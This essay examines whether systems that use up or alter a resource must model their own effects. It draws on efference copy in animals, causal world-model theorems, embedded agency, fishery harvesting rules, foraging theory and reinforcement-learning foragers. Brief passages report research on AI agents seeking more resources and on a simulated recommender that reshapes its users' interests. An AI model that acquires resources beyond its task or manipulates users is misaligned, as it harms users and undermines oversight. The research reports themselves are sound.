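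Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. To avoid it, the network has to treat its own action as an intervention, which gives no evidence about where the prize already was. That requires some causal knowledge, because a probability of 1 would be correct if someone placed the prize in whichever box the network opened.

The problem doesn't arise if the network receives all the information the expert had. A pump controller with its own weather forecast could safely imitate the farmer.

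### Subtracting one's own effect

Animals have a similar problem with their senses. When a fly turns left, its surroundings slide to the right across its eyes, just as they would if the fly stayed still and the surroundings moved. Many animals seem to solve the problem with an *efference copy*, which works in four steps:

1. The part of the brain that controls movement sends a command to the muscles and a copy of it to the part that processes sensation.
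2. The brain uses the copy to predict what the movement will do to the senses.
3. It subtracts this prediction from what the senses actually register.
4. It treats whatever is left as a change in the outside world.

If a fly turns left at 100 degrees per second, its brain should predict that the scene will move right at 100 degrees per second. If the scene actually moves at 130, the remaining 30 came from something else, such as a gust of wind.

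Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt proposed this in 1950. *A History of Corollary Discharge* (Fukutomi and Carlson, 2020) describes von Holst and Mittelstaedt's best-known experiment. A fly at rest turns by reflex to follow moving surroundings, but this reflex doesn't interfere when the fly turns of its own accord. To test whether the brain switches the reflex off during voluntary movement, they rotated a fly's head by 180 degrees about its long axis, which reversed the direction in which the scene moved across its eyes. If the reflex had been off, the fly should have moved normally, but once it started to turn, it kept circling.

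The fly circled because its brain subtracted the motion it predicted from the motion its eyes registered. When the fly turned left at 100 degrees per second, its brain predicted rightward motion at that speed, but the rotated eyes registered leftward motion instead. The difference was 200 degrees per second leftward, so the reflex turned the fly further left. In darkness, with no moving scene, the fly's movements looked fairly normal, according to *The Efference Copy Signal as a Key Mechanism for Consciousness*.

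Later work on electric fish showed that an animal can learn to predict how its own actions affect its senses. African mormyrid fish produce electric pulses to communicate and to sense nearby objects. They also have receptors that detect the much weaker electric fields of their prey, and each pulse disturbs these receptors for about a tenth of a second. If the brain ignored the receptors during that time, the fish could miss its prey.

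The neuroscientist Curtis Bell paralysed such a fish, so that its brain still sent the command for a pulse but no pulse followed. He then delivered an artificial pulse with every command. Neurons that receive input from these receptors responded strongly at first, but much less after several minutes. When Bell stopped the artificial pulses, the neurons responded to the command alone, which they hadn't done before the experiment. This response was roughly the inverse of the original one, as one would expect if the brain was still subtracting a pulse that no longer came. This response gradually faded as the brain adjusted.

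The voltmeter pump could use the same method. Suppose running the pump lowers the voltage by about 0.7 volts. A controller could add 0.8 volts to the reading whenever it has switched the pump on, and run the pump if the corrected reading is above 12.6. At every reading, it would act exactly like the pump with two thresholds, at 11.8 and 12.6 volts. But the controller has a very small used model, because it predicts its own effect on the reading and uses that prediction to decide, while the two-threshold pump has none. They would act differently only if the controller could also learn, as the fish does. If a blocked pipe made the voltage drop by 1.2 volts, the controller could then correct its allowance, while an electrician would have to reset the two-threshold pump.

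*A primer on corollary discharges* reports signals of this broad kind throughout the animal kingdom, including in nematode worms and crickets. In the simplest nervous systems they mostly filter sensations and block reflexes, which may take very little prediction. Even the fish predicts only how a command its brain has already sent will affect its senses. To choose how much to eat from a patch of food, an animal would have to predict the effects of commands its brain hasn't sent, and predict what happens to the food itself. These experiments didn't test for either ability.

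### Coping with a changed world

A controller that knew how sunshine and pumping each affect the battery could have replaced the farmer without being misled by the farmer's records. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent needs roughly this kind of causal knowledge if it can cope with enough changes in its surroundings. Their theorem varies the world while keeping the goal fixed, the reverse of the later theorem about agents with many goals.

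The changes are *local interventions*. Each one changes a variable's values by a rule that ignores all other variables, such as making every day cloudy or raising every temperature by five degrees. The agent must also handle mixtures, in which one intervention happens with probability $q$ and another with probability $1-q$. Someone tells the agent which change or mixture to expect, and in every case its expected score must be within $\delta$ of the best possible score, without practice.

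Suppose a dispatcher guesses each morning whether a solar battery will be full or low by evening, and scores a point for each correct guess. On cloudy days the battery ends up low with probability 0.7. An experimenter tells the dispatcher that the day will be cloudy with probability $q$, and that otherwise someone will swap in a full battery. The chance of a low battery is then $0.7q$. A flawless dispatcher switches from guessing "full" to guessing "low" when this chance passes one half, at $q = 5/7$. If the experimenter sees the switch there, they can recover the 0.7 by dividing 0.5 by 5/7. By asking similar questions about sunny days, they could learn whether the weather affects the battery, and by how much.

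Richens and Everitt show that for a flawless agent, this method recovers the whole network of causes that affect the score, including all the probabilities, in almost every environment. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as a variable that changes how widely the results vary but not their average. If the agent is slightly imperfect, the errors grow in proportion to $\delta$, and weak causal links may be impossible to detect. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to work out a good policy after any of these changes.

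Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment. To judge immediately which patients are at risk, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

The most important assumption for the question of resources is that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment. The dispatcher's guess, for example, does nothing to the battery. The theorem therefore covers the sun's effect on the battery but not the pump's. Richens and Everitt made this assumption to simplify the proofs, and expected that others could remove it.

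Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extended the result to agents that do affect their environment. In a workshop version, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, they still assume that whoever recovers the model already knows the direct effects of the agent's decision. In one of their examples, an agent controls a lawn sprinkler. An experimenter could use the agent's choices to work out how the month affects the chance of rain, but would need to know beforehand how the sprinkler wets the grass.

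That assumption is weaker when the agent acts repeatedly, because the experimenter needs to know only the effects that occur within the same time step. For example, if each step is an hour and pumping lowers the battery's charge at the start of the next hour, the method could recover the pump's effect on the battery. The agent's effect may also change over time. Ceriscioli and Mohan point out that anyone who studied a farm's irrigation on two rainy days would conclude that irrigation has no effect on the soil.

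A forum essay, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, praises the original theorem but raises two objections, one of which is that a real agent has to detect changes through its own sensors, whereas the theorem's agent is told about them from outside the world. Yamin and colleagues make a similar point about this whole line of theorems. Richens and Everitt had already answered that adapting to an announced change is easier than adapting to an unannounced one, so any knowledge needed for the easier task is also needed for the harder one.

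That answer is right about agents that respond well immediately. But the mouse that switches sides whenever it misses the cheese adapts to worse ice after a few failures, without any causal model. So the theorem applies to a system that must avoid those failures, such as a robot whose first mistake about its battery would leave it stranded.

The essay's other objection is that the theorem shows only that a model can be recovered, not that the system uses it. The same is true of the many-goals theorem.

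Nayebi shows a further limit on what such methods can recover. Competence at a range of goals can reveal what an agent's actions would do, but *counterfactuals* require further assumptions. A counterfactual is about what would have happened on one particular occasion, such as whether the battery that went flat yesterday would have lasted if the pump had run an hour less. An agent doesn't need to know that to decide how long to pump today, though it might help the owner decide whether to blame the pump or the weather.

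### Thinking uses resources too

An agent's calculations also affect its resources, because they take time and energy. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by the AI alignment researchers Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, contrasts two agents. Alexei plays a video game that he can hold entirely in his mind, and he never has to think about himself because he isn't in the game. Emmy is part of the world she acts on. A fully detailed model of that world would include a fully detailed model of Emmy, which would have to be as big as she is and would leave no room for anything else.

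For example, suppose a robot has 1,000 bits of memory. Recording the exact state of that memory would take all 1,000 bits, leaving none to record the state of the battery. The robot could still store its own design, because a design can be much shorter than a record of everything the machine is doing. Von Neumann's machine carries a complete description of how to build it.

The robot would also take too long to predict its own thoughts. If it needs ten seconds to plan a route, it generally can't predict exactly what it will decide, or how much energy deciding will use, without doing much of the planning. Doing that planning twice uses more energy, which the prediction would also have to include.

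Standard theories of ideal agents avoid these difficulties by placing the agent outside the world. The best known describes AIXI, an agent that considers every computable environment but isn't itself computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that if the environment contained a second AIXI, the first could not consider the true environment.

An agent that could predict its own actions perfectly might still be unable to work out their effects. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that must choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill and is certain it will take the $5. To calculate what it would get by taking the $10, it might divide the probability of taking the $10 and getting $10 by the probability of taking the $10. Both probabilities are zero, so the result is undefined.

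One remedy is for the agent to act at random occasionally, so that it sees what other actions do. But an action may have different results when done rarely than when done regularly. For example, a security guard might get away with a single unpredictable theft, but nobody would hire a guard who stole habitually.

Managing a resource rarely requires a detailed self-model. Suppose the robot's processor uses 20 watts and its software stops planning after 30 seconds, so planning a route uses at most 600 joules, or about 0.17 watt-hours. If the battery holds 100 watt-hours and the trip takes 40, a reserve of one watt-hour covers six rounds of planning, regardless of what the processor computes during them. Demski and Garrabrant similarly point out that people plan their driving route through a new city but not their individual steps.

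Totals are often easier to predict than their parts. Suppose a software agent spends an average of $0.40 on each step of a task, with a standard deviation of $0.20, and the costs of different steps are independent. It can't predict the cost of a single step very well, but 36 steps will cost about $14.40, with a standard deviation of only $1.20, so it can be fairly confident of staying below $18. The total is harder to predict if the costs rise together, for example because a difficult bug makes every step longer. In the worst case the standard deviation for 36 steps would be $7.20, and the agent would do better to keep checking its balance.

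A coarse model can also give an agent a reason to seek more resources. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), an agent that accounts for its own limits, including limited computing power, will choose actions to increase its resources.

### Changing one's own inputs without representing it

A learning system can change the data it will later receive, and even benefit from the change, without representing that effect. Krueger and colleagues named such a change *auto-induced distributional shift*. They tested for it with very simple learners, including one that plays a game against its own past choices. The table shows that learner's reward in each round.

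| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

The learner loses half a point now if it cooperates but gains a full point in the next round, much like leaving some food for tomorrow. The researchers set the learner to maximise only its present reward, so it should always defect. Its policy is a single number that sets its probability of defecting.

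With ordinary training, the learners almost always defected. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often cooperated. One reason is that when the program compared scores, the learners that happened to cooperate were benefiting from their own earlier restraint. A single number can't contain a forecast of the next round, so the outer training process selected for restraint, much as selection can favour prudent phages.

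Another learner cooperated without any such selection. It kept an estimate of what each action earned and usually took the one with the higher estimate. In three of five runs, it went on cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. It mostly earned 0 while it was mostly cooperating and −0.5 while it was mostly defecting, so its estimates credited the present action with what the previous one had earned. The farmer's records are misleading for the same reason, with the weather in place of the previous action. The learner's mistake left it better off. The following year, Ortega and colleagues described a related confusion in sequence models, which can take their own output as evidence.

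Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose choices affected what users liked and whether they came back. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but also made its audience and their interests change more. After a few hundred rounds, usually only one type of user was left. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. The researchers built these effects on users into the simulation, so it can't show how common they are in real recommenders, but it shows that changing the training method can strengthen them.

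To fix this, the researchers kept moving each learner to a different copy of its environment, so that another learner benefited from its earlier actions. In the simple tests, this brought the learners' behaviour close to what the researchers intended, but it didn't work for the recommender.

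## When use depletes the resource: feedback rules and prediction compared

Krueger and colleagues' simplest learners changed their own later rewards without representing that they did so. Unlike a fishing boat, though, they did not draw on a supply that could run out. According to the numbered argument, a system in the boat's position must model its effect on the fish, because premise 4 includes that effect in what the system's actions do.

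Suppose an automated boat fishes a lake that can hold 100 tonnes of fish. In each round the boat takes its catch, and the fish that remain then double, up to the limit of 100. If the stock is $x$ and the catch is $h$, the next round's stock is

$$x' = \min\big(2(x-h),\ 100\big)$$

If the lake starts full, a boat that always takes 50 tonnes can go on forever, because the remaining 50 double to 100. The table compares what happens after a disease cuts the stock to 80, for this boat and for one that follows the rule "leave 50", taking everything above 50 tonnes and nothing if the stock is lower.

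| Round | Stock with a fixed catch of 50 | Catch | Stock with "leave 50" | Catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 50 | 80 | 30 |
| 2 | 60 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 100 | 50 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 |

After two rounds, the boat with the fixed catch has caught 20 tonnes more than the second boat, but by the fourth its lake has no fish left. The second boat takes less in the first round and has a full lake in the next. It uses feedback, because it measures the stock before each catch, but it makes no predictions.

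Hilker and Liz (2020), in *Threshold harvesting as a conservation or exploitation strategy in population management*, explain the difference by the share of the stock that each rule removes. A fixed catch of 50 removes half of a full lake, 63% of a stock of 80 and 83% of a stock of 60, so it does the most damage when the stock is low. "Leave 50" removes 50%, 38% and 17% of the same stocks. A boat that always took half would fall between these two rules. It would catch 40 tonnes a round from a stock of 80, and the lake would never refill. Hilker and Liz also prove that, for a broad class of population models, leaving a fixed amount never makes a stable population unstable, which the other two rules can do. The main disadvantages of leaving a fixed amount are that the catch varies a lot, sometimes falling to zero, and that the rule needs an up-to-date measurement of the stock.

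The rule is enough for this lake because three conditions hold, each of which can fail: the boat's readings are current and accurate, the fish grow as they did when somebody chose the number 50, and waiting restores a low stock.

### Where the number 50 comes from

If the boat leaves $s$ tonnes of fish, its next catch will be $\min(2s, 100) - s$. Leaving 40 tonnes gives a catch of 40, leaving 50 gives 50, and leaving 60 gives 40, so leaving 50 is best. Anyone who works this out has to predict how the fish stock will grow after each possible catch, but they can do that once, before launching the boat.

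Fishery managers do much the same with a growth curve. *Pretty darn good control* (Montealegre-Mora, Lapeyrolerie and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard model, in which a stock of size $X$ grows by $rX(1 - X/K)$ per year, where $K$ is the largest stock the water can support and $r$ is the growth rate when fish are scarce. If $K$ is 1,000 tonnes and $r$ is 0.4, a stock of 200 tonnes grows by 64 tonnes a year, one of 500 by 100, and one of 800 by 64. Growth is fastest at $K/2$ whatever the value of $r$, so the best rule is to leave $K/2$ in the water, and the manager can follow it without knowing $r$.

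Reed (1979), in *Optimal escapement levels in stochastic and deterministic harvesting models*, proved that under fairly general conditions the best policy is still to leave a fixed amount when growth is unpredictable, provided the manager can measure the stock accurately before each catch. That amount is usually the same as if growth were certain. *Asymptotic Analysis of Empirical Dynamic Programming in Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026), which uses a similar harvesting problem as an example, explains that the best amount to leave is the same every time because what happens next depends only on how much the boat leaves, not on how much was there before. The boat can therefore set its catch without forecasting anything.

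No one could work out how the fish grow by looking at the boat's rule, either, because leaving 50 is best both if the fish double up to a limit of 100 and if they quadruple up to a limit of 200. The boat has a large and rapid effect on a resource it depends on, and manages that effect as well as any system could, but it contains no model of the effect that it uses or that anyone could recover. If the numbered argument is about what every such system must have inside it, the boat is a counterexample, unless the system includes whoever chose the number 50.

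### When growth changes

Suppose the water warms and the remaining fish now grow by a factor of only 1.5 per round. "Leave 50" still keeps the stock alive. The 50 tonnes grow to 75, and the boat takes 25. But leaving 66.7 tonnes would refill the lake and give a catch of 33.3, so the boat now loses a quarter of what it could have. (The fixed catch of 50 would empty the lake in three rounds.)

A boat with a model could correct this quickly. It left 50 tonnes and found 75, so the growth factor must be 1.5. If the model also includes the lake's capacity of 100 tonnes, the boat can calculate that it should leave $100/1.5$ tonnes.

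A boat without a model could try leaving different amounts, but it would have to keep to each amount for several rounds before comparing them. If it leaves 55 tonnes instead of 50, its catch first falls from 25 to 20, then rises to 27.5. If it leaves 45, its catch first rises to 30, then falls to 22.5. A boat that judged each amount by the first catch would therefore learn to leave less and less. If growth also varies at random, the boat may need many more rounds for each amount.

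Montealegre-Mora and colleagues trained a neural network by trial and error to set catches in simulated fisheries, without giving it a model of the fish or having it build one. With a single species, the network arrived at the known rule of leaving a fixed amount of fish. With three interacting species, two of which it could catch, it did better than the best fixed rules of the usual kinds, and still did so when one species' growth rate drifted steadily. Its policy still set an amount to leave, but that amount depended on the stocks of the other species.

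This is good evidence that a system can manage a complicated resource without an explicit model of it. But the network learned in a simulator, which was itself a model somebody had built, and a collapse there only ended the run. The network also had exact measurements of every stock.

### When readings arrive late

Suppose the fish double again, but the boat's reading is always one round old. This normally makes no difference, because the stock is 100 tonnes every round. But suppose the boat takes 80 tonnes from a full lake to fill an exceptional order. The remaining 20 tonnes double to 40, but the reading still shows 100. Following its rule, the boat tries to take 50 tonnes and catches all 40 that are left.

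A boat that allowed for its own effect on the stock would subtract its last catch of 80 tonnes from its reading of 100, double the result and infer that the lake holds 40 tonnes, so it would wait. A round later, the stock would be 80 tonnes. The boat's reading would be 40 and its last catch zero, so it would infer 80 and take 30. Like the pump controller that corrects its voltage reading for its own load, this boat has and uses a small model of its own effects.

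That helps only with changes the boat itself caused. Suppose it takes the usual 50 tonnes, and then an unseen disease leaves a stock of 45. The last reading was 100, so each boat concludes that it can take 50 and destroys the stock. More frequent readings would help the boats detect such a loss, but a better model of fishing wouldn't.

The designer could also avoid the first disaster without a prediction, for example by forbidding catches above 50 or making the boat skip a round after any larger catch. Either rule works if the designer thought of the problem beforehand.

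Lawson and Braverman (2022), in *Optimality and Sustainability of Delayed Impulsive Harvesting*, studied late readings more generally. In their model, each harvest removes a fixed fraction of what the stock was some number of harvests ago. The delay doesn't change the best steady yield, because in a steady state the old reading is still correct. But it can make that steady state unstable, so that small disturbances grow. At the best harvest rate, readings one harvest old never cause instability. Their condition implies that readings two harvests old cause it if the best harvest is more than about 62% of the stock, and readings three harvests old if it is more than about 45%. If the best harvest is half the stock, for example, the population could tolerate a delay of two harvests but not three.

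Delay also makes sudden extinction possible in their model, for the same reason as in the lake: a quota based on an earlier, larger stock can exceed the entire remaining stock. Lawson and Braverman note that models without delay usually predict a gradual decline, so they mostly fail to explain why some overexploited populations disappear suddenly.

### When readings are unreliable

Memarzadeh and Boettiger (2018), in *Resolving the measurement uncertainty paradox in ecological management*, ask what a manager should do after stock readings of 51, 54, 49, 51 and 75. A manager who trusts each reading and always leaves 50 would catch 1, 4, 0, 1 and 25. But the last reading is more likely to be wrong than the stock is to have suddenly grown by about half.

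The average of the five readings is 56, so a manager who used it would take only 6. Averaging needs memory but no model. However, an average responds slowly to real changes in the stock, including those caused by the manager's own catch. After a very large catch, the average of the last five readings would be much too high, as a late reading would be.

To judge whether a surprising reading is accurate, a manager has to know what to expect, which depends on the last catch. If the boat left 20 tonnes in the example lake, the manager should expect a reading of 40, and 75 is probably a mistake. If the boat left 40 tonnes, the manager should expect 80, and 75 is believable.

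Memarzadeh and Boettiger simulated a manager that keeps a probability for each possible size of the fish stock, updates these probabilities after every catch and every reading, and plans ahead using a model of how the stock grows. They ran 100 simulations of each strategy at each level of measurement error. With perfect readings, this manager and the rule of leaving a fixed amount of fish did almost equally well. When readings were typically wrong by 15%, many of the stocks under the fixed rule died out, while this manager kept its stock near the target and earned nearly as much as it would have with perfect readings. It also did well when it assumed errors of 15% and there were none, so it didn't need to know exactly how bad its readings were.

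The researchers gave the manager an exact model of how the simulated fish grow, which favours prediction. They also didn't let the fixed rule adjust its target to allow for the errors.

In *Fishery Management Under Multiple Uncertainty*, Sethi, Costello and colleagues (2004) tested policies that could adjust how many fish to leave. In their hardest case, growth, stock readings and actual catches could each be off by up to 50% in either direction. Even the best fixed target, leaving 69% of the largest stock the water could support, led to extinction within 50 years 57% of the time. The best policy they found had no extinctions and earned 42% more than that target.

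But that better policy also used only the latest reading and, once computed, required no forecasting. It differed from the fixed rule by leaving more fish when the reading was high, in case the reading was too high. When only the readings were very unreliable, the best policy took nothing below a reading of about 30, and above that left roughly 0.3 tonnes of every extra tonne. At a reading of 60 it would leave about 39, and at 100 about 51. So poor sensing alone doesn't mean the boat needs a forecast, because a rule that leaves more fish at high readings can prevent many of the disasters. Sethi and colleagues acknowledge that a manager who also used past readings could do better still.

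### Leaving a patch at the right time

Many animals deplete their food one patch at a time, so they have to decide when to leave for the next patch. The biologist Eric Charnov published a solution in 1976, called the marginal value theorem. As *Foraging as an ethological framework for neuroscience* explains it, the best time to leave is when the rate of intake in the patch falls below the average for the whole environment, counting travel time.

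Let $f(T)$ be the food an animal gets by staying in a patch for time $T$, and let $t$ be the travel time between patches. Its average intake is $f(T)/(t+T)$, which is highest at the time $T^*$ when

$$f'(T^*) = \frac{f(T^*)}{t + T^*}$$

The left side is the current rate of intake, and the right side is the average rate. Staying raises the average until the current rate falls to that level, and staying longer lowers it.

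Suppose a bush yields 10 berries a minute at first, and the rate falls steadily by 2 with each minute of picking. If the walk between bushes takes eight minutes, a forager should stay at each bush for four. It then gets 24 berries every 12 minutes, an average of 2 a minute, the same as its picking rate when it leaves. If the walk takes two and a quarter minutes, it should leave after three, when its average and picking rates are both 4 a minute.

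The forager can find the right time to leave a bush without knowing how fast bushes run out. Suppose the walk takes eight minutes and the forager first expects an average of 4 berries a minute. It leaves the first bush after three minutes with 21 berries, which is about 1.9 a minute over the 11 minutes including the walk. If it uses that average as its expectation at the next bush, it stays for just over four minutes and gets almost exactly 2 a minute.

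The forager can even adjust to a change in how its picking affects the bushes. Suppose the rate now falls by 4 berries a minute for each minute of picking. The forager still leaves when the rate reaches 2 berries a minute, which now takes two minutes, and gets 12 berries in ten minutes. Its average drops to 1.2 berries a minute, so at the next bush it picks until the rate falls to 1.2, which is very close to the best it can do. It passes the adaptation test because it now keeps picking at a rate that used to make it leave, yet nothing in it represents depletion.

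A small prediction helps when food comes in lumps. *Disentangling the roles of dopamine and noradrenaline in the exploration-exploitation tradeoff* gives a version of the rule for people picking apples in a computer task. Each harvest from a tree yields a fraction $\kappa$ of the one before, and the picker should leave if

$$\kappa r < \rho h$$

where $r$ is the last harvest, $\rho$ is the average number of apples per second and $h$ is how long a harvest takes. For example, if the last harvest was 6 apples and $\kappa$ is 0.8, the next should be 4.8. If the picker could expect 5 apples elsewhere in the same time, it should leave now. A picker who compared the last harvest with the average would stay for one more and lose 0.2 of an apple. In this case the forecast is worth very little, but it would be worth more if each harvest removed most of what was left.

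The theorem also assumes that food arrives predictably and that the forager knows what the environment is like. Natural environments seldom meet these conditions, as Webb, Steffan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Foraging Under Uncertainty Follows the Marginal Value Theorem with Bayesian Updating*. A later paper on the work, *Foraging animals use dynamic Bayesian updating to model meta-uncertainty in environment representations*, compared models based on the theorem with three simpler rules: leaving after a fixed time, after a fixed number of rewards, or after a fixed wait since the last reward. The models predicted how long mice stayed better than the rules did. This suggests that mice do more than follow a timer or a count, but it isn't evidence that they forecast depletion, because a forager can follow the theorem without doing so.

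### What a model of depletion is worth

When food arrives at random, a forager can't directly observe its current rate of intake. A long wait might mean that the patch is empty, that it was always poor, or that the forager was unlucky. Kilpatrick and El Hady (2026), in *Resource depletion accelerates rate learning but not composition learning in patch foraging*, calculated and simulated how much a model helps in this situation.

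In the main comparison, a forager at first finds an average of 4 items per unit of time in a rich patch and 1 in a poor patch. Each item it eats lowers the rate by 0.25, so a rich patch holds 16 items and a poor one holds 4. Travelling between patches takes 5 units of time.

Depletion helps a forager tell whether a patch is rich or poor, because waits lengthen much more in a poor patch. After three items, the average wait has grown from 0.25 to about 0.31 in a rich patch and from 1 to 4 in a poor one. Kilpatrick and El Hady calculate that, where all patches are alike and fairly rich, a forager can learn their starting rate nearly three times as fast as it could without depletion. Depletion doesn't help it learn what share of patches are rich any faster, because each patch is only one example, however long the forager stays.

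To benefit, the forager has to account for how its own eating depletes each patch. If it assumed the supply never fell, it would judge every patch to be poorer than it was at the start, and its estimate of the share of rich patches would stay wrong no matter how many it visited.

The next table gives several foragers' long-run intake as a percentage of what a forager would get if it knew on arrival whether each patch was rich or poor.

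| Forager | Intake |
|---|---|
| Uses a model to estimate the patch's current rate, and leaves when this falls below its average intake | 95–96% |
| Follows the best possible rule based only on the number of items eaten and the time since the last one | 95.3% |
| Follows the best fixed waiting time | 89.3% |
| Learns a waiting time from reward | 74–80% |

So the model gains about 20 percentage points over a rule learned from reward, but almost nothing over the best rule someone could have supplied. That rule encodes a fact about the patches, much as "leave 50" encodes a fact about the lake. A forager following it gives up quickly until it has eaten more items than a poor patch can hold. The patch must then be rich, so the forager waits about ten times as long before giving up.

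The 20-point gap probably overstates the value of forecasting itself. The learner could choose only among fixed waiting times, so it could have reached at most 89.3%. That restriction accounts for about 6 points of its shortfall, and the rest comes from not finding the best waiting time. The forager with the model already knew that there were two kinds of patch and exactly how much each item lowered the rate.

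Kilpatrick and El Hady then gave the model a wrong depletion rate and too narrow a range of beliefs for experience to correct it. The forager still beat the best fixed waiting time as long as the rate it believed in was between 22% too low and 47% too high. With a true rate of 0.25, that is from about 0.20 to 0.37. Outside that range, a forager with no model and a well-chosen waiting time does better. (The comparison is with the 89.3% rule, not the 95.3% one, which the model barely beats even when it is right.)

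A forager that overestimates depletion leaves too early and loses a little more food the larger its error. One that underestimates depletion can get stuck at an empty patch. For example, if it believes that each item it eats lowers the rate by only 0.15, then after eating all 16 items in a rich patch, it still expects to find 1.6 items per unit of time. That is more than its average, so it keeps waiting, whereas a forager with a simple time limit would have left.

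Being too certain about the current patch was also harmful. A forager that used a single best estimate of the depletion rate lost only 0.3 points. One that also treated its best guess about whether the patch was rich as certain lost another 8.8 points and did worse than a forager that used the best fixed waiting time. The depletion rate is the same in every patch, so experience can correct a poor estimate of it, but the forager has to guess again whether each new patch is rich and can be wrong each time.

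How much a forager can gain from a model depends on how much the patches vary. When all the patches are alike, the best rule without a model gets 99.9% of the possible intake, and the forager can count what it has eaten and leave at the right number. If the patches vary in richness by more than about 24% either side of the average, a fixed count does worse than a fixed waiting time. A designer therefore has to know something about the environment to choose the right simple rule.

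### Tipping points and losses that feedback can't correct

Some populations die out once they fall below a certain size, for example because the survivors can't find mates. Hilker and Liz compared the three harvesting rules in a model with such a tipping point, gradually increasing how much each one took. With a fixed catch, the population collapsed from about 50% of its unfished size. With a fixed share, it collapsed from about 32%. Under the rule of leaving a fixed amount, it collapsed only when that amount was as low as the tipping point, about 5%. A feedback rule can therefore protect a population with a tipping point very well if somebody has set the rule's target high enough.

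Finding the target by trial and error is much more dangerous. Suppose fish in another lake increase fivefold each round, up to 100 tonnes, but die out if fewer than 20 tonnes remain. If a boat starts by leaving 50 tonnes and lowers this by 5 at a time, its steady catch rises from 50 to 80 tonnes, and every result is a reason to take more. At the next step it catches 85 tonnes and leaves 15, and the fish die out.

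A model would save this boat only if it included the tipping point, which the boat could not have inferred from its own catches. That information would have to come from biology or from other lakes, and a boat without a forecast could use it just as well by setting a fixed minimum.

Many resources don't grow back during a task. For these, a rule like "leave 50" doesn't work as a permanent policy, because half the supply would never be used. The right amount to leave depends on how much the rest of the task requires.

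Suppose a drone with a 100 watt-hour battery has to fly out as far as it can and return. In still air it uses 3 watt-hours per kilometre, so it can follow the rule "turn back at 50%", which takes it 16.7 kilometres out. On a windy day it uses 2 watt-hours per kilometre on the way out and 4 on the way back. The same rule now takes it 25 kilometres out, and it runs out of power halfway home. Its battery gauge was accurate and up to date throughout, but it showed the higher drain only after the drone had turned round, when it was already too far out to get home.

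A more cautious rule, turning back at 67% charge, would leave just enough to return in that wind, but on calm days it would cut the drone's reach from 16.7 kilometres to 11.1. A drone that measured the wind and predicted how much charge the return flight would use could go 16.7 kilometres out in either case. Its owner has to decide whether the extra 5.6 kilometres on calm days are worth buying a wind sensor and relying on a forecast that might be wrong.

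## How AI agents manage limited resources in experiments

The drone ran out of power because nothing in it predicted how much the flight home would use. An AI agent that exhausts its supply may also have failed to predict its own use, or it may have predicted the shortage and kept consuming anyway. Or, if it shared the supply with other agents, it may have been willing to hold back but unable to get the others to do the same.

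When five agents fish the same lake, an experimenter can check whether an agent predicts how its catch will affect the stock by asking it how many fish there will be next month. If it answers correctly and still overfishes, poor prediction isn't the cause. Giving the agent its own lake removes the need to coordinate, and telling it how much it can catch without depleting the lake removes most of the need to predict.

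### Leaving a patch with and without a learned model

Experiments with one agent avoid the coordination problem. In *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025) tested a single forager that moves between two patches of food. Each step in a patch yields 1% less than the step before, and the patch darkens as its yield falls. The patches are 3, 5, 7 or 9 squares apart. By the marginal value theorem, an agent that walks straight across should stay in each patch for about 24 steps when the patches are 3 squares apart and about 40 when they are 9 apart.

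The researchers compared three algorithms that learn by trial and error. DreamerV2 learns a model that predicts its observations and rewards, and trains its policy on 15-step sequences that the model generates. PPO and R2D2 don't learn a model of this kind. R2D2 never learned the task. In 25 test runs at each distance, DreamerV2 stayed for close to the best number of steps, though usually slightly too long. PPO stayed far too long, and longest on the map where it should have left soonest.

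Fonseca and colleagues conclude that anticipation, and not reward-seeking alone, produces efficient foraging. Their comparison doesn't establish this, because DreamerV2 and PPO differ in many ways besides the world model, the researchers tuned neither for the task, and they trained each only three times. PPO also wandered between patches. If a crossing takes 30 steps instead of 3, the best time to spend in a patch is about 69 steps, so some of PPO's overstaying may have been right given its slow crossings.

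A forager could also do well here without predicting anything, because the patch's colour shows how much is left. It could leave when the brightness falls to about 79% on the map with the nearest patches and 67% on the map with the farthest.

Still, DreamerV2 has a model of its own effect on the patch. When the researchers had the trained network predict 50 steps ahead and turned the predictions into pictures, these showed the patch changing colour. The network uses such predictions mostly in training. The finished policy picks each action without first predicting the results of the alternatives, although it uses the model's running summary of what the agent has seen. So most of the forecasting happens before the agent starts work, as it did for the fishing boat with the rule "leave 50".

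### Staying fed without an explicit model

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, gave a PPO agent a harder task. Their simulated world, ForageWorld, is a grid of 96 by 96 squares, and the agent sees only a 9 by 11 area at a time. The agent eats cows, which appear at fixed places and wander off. Once it has eaten the cows in one area, it has to go elsewhere and come back later. It also has to drink, sleep and avoid predators. It earns 0.5 points per step while its health, food, drink and energy are all above half, and 0.2 points less for each one that falls below.

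The agent has a memory of 512 numbers and no component that predicts how the world will change, yet it learned to survive for a long time. In a new arena, it first explored in widening loops and later went straight back to places where it had found food. It preferred patches where it had eaten less, seen more cows and met fewer predators. A version without the memory did much worse.

The agent could avoid patches it had already eaten from with only a record of past meals, so this behaviour doesn't show that it accounted for its own effect on the food. An agent that forecast how the cows come back might also favour patches it hadn't visited for a while, but this one preferred patches it had visited recently.

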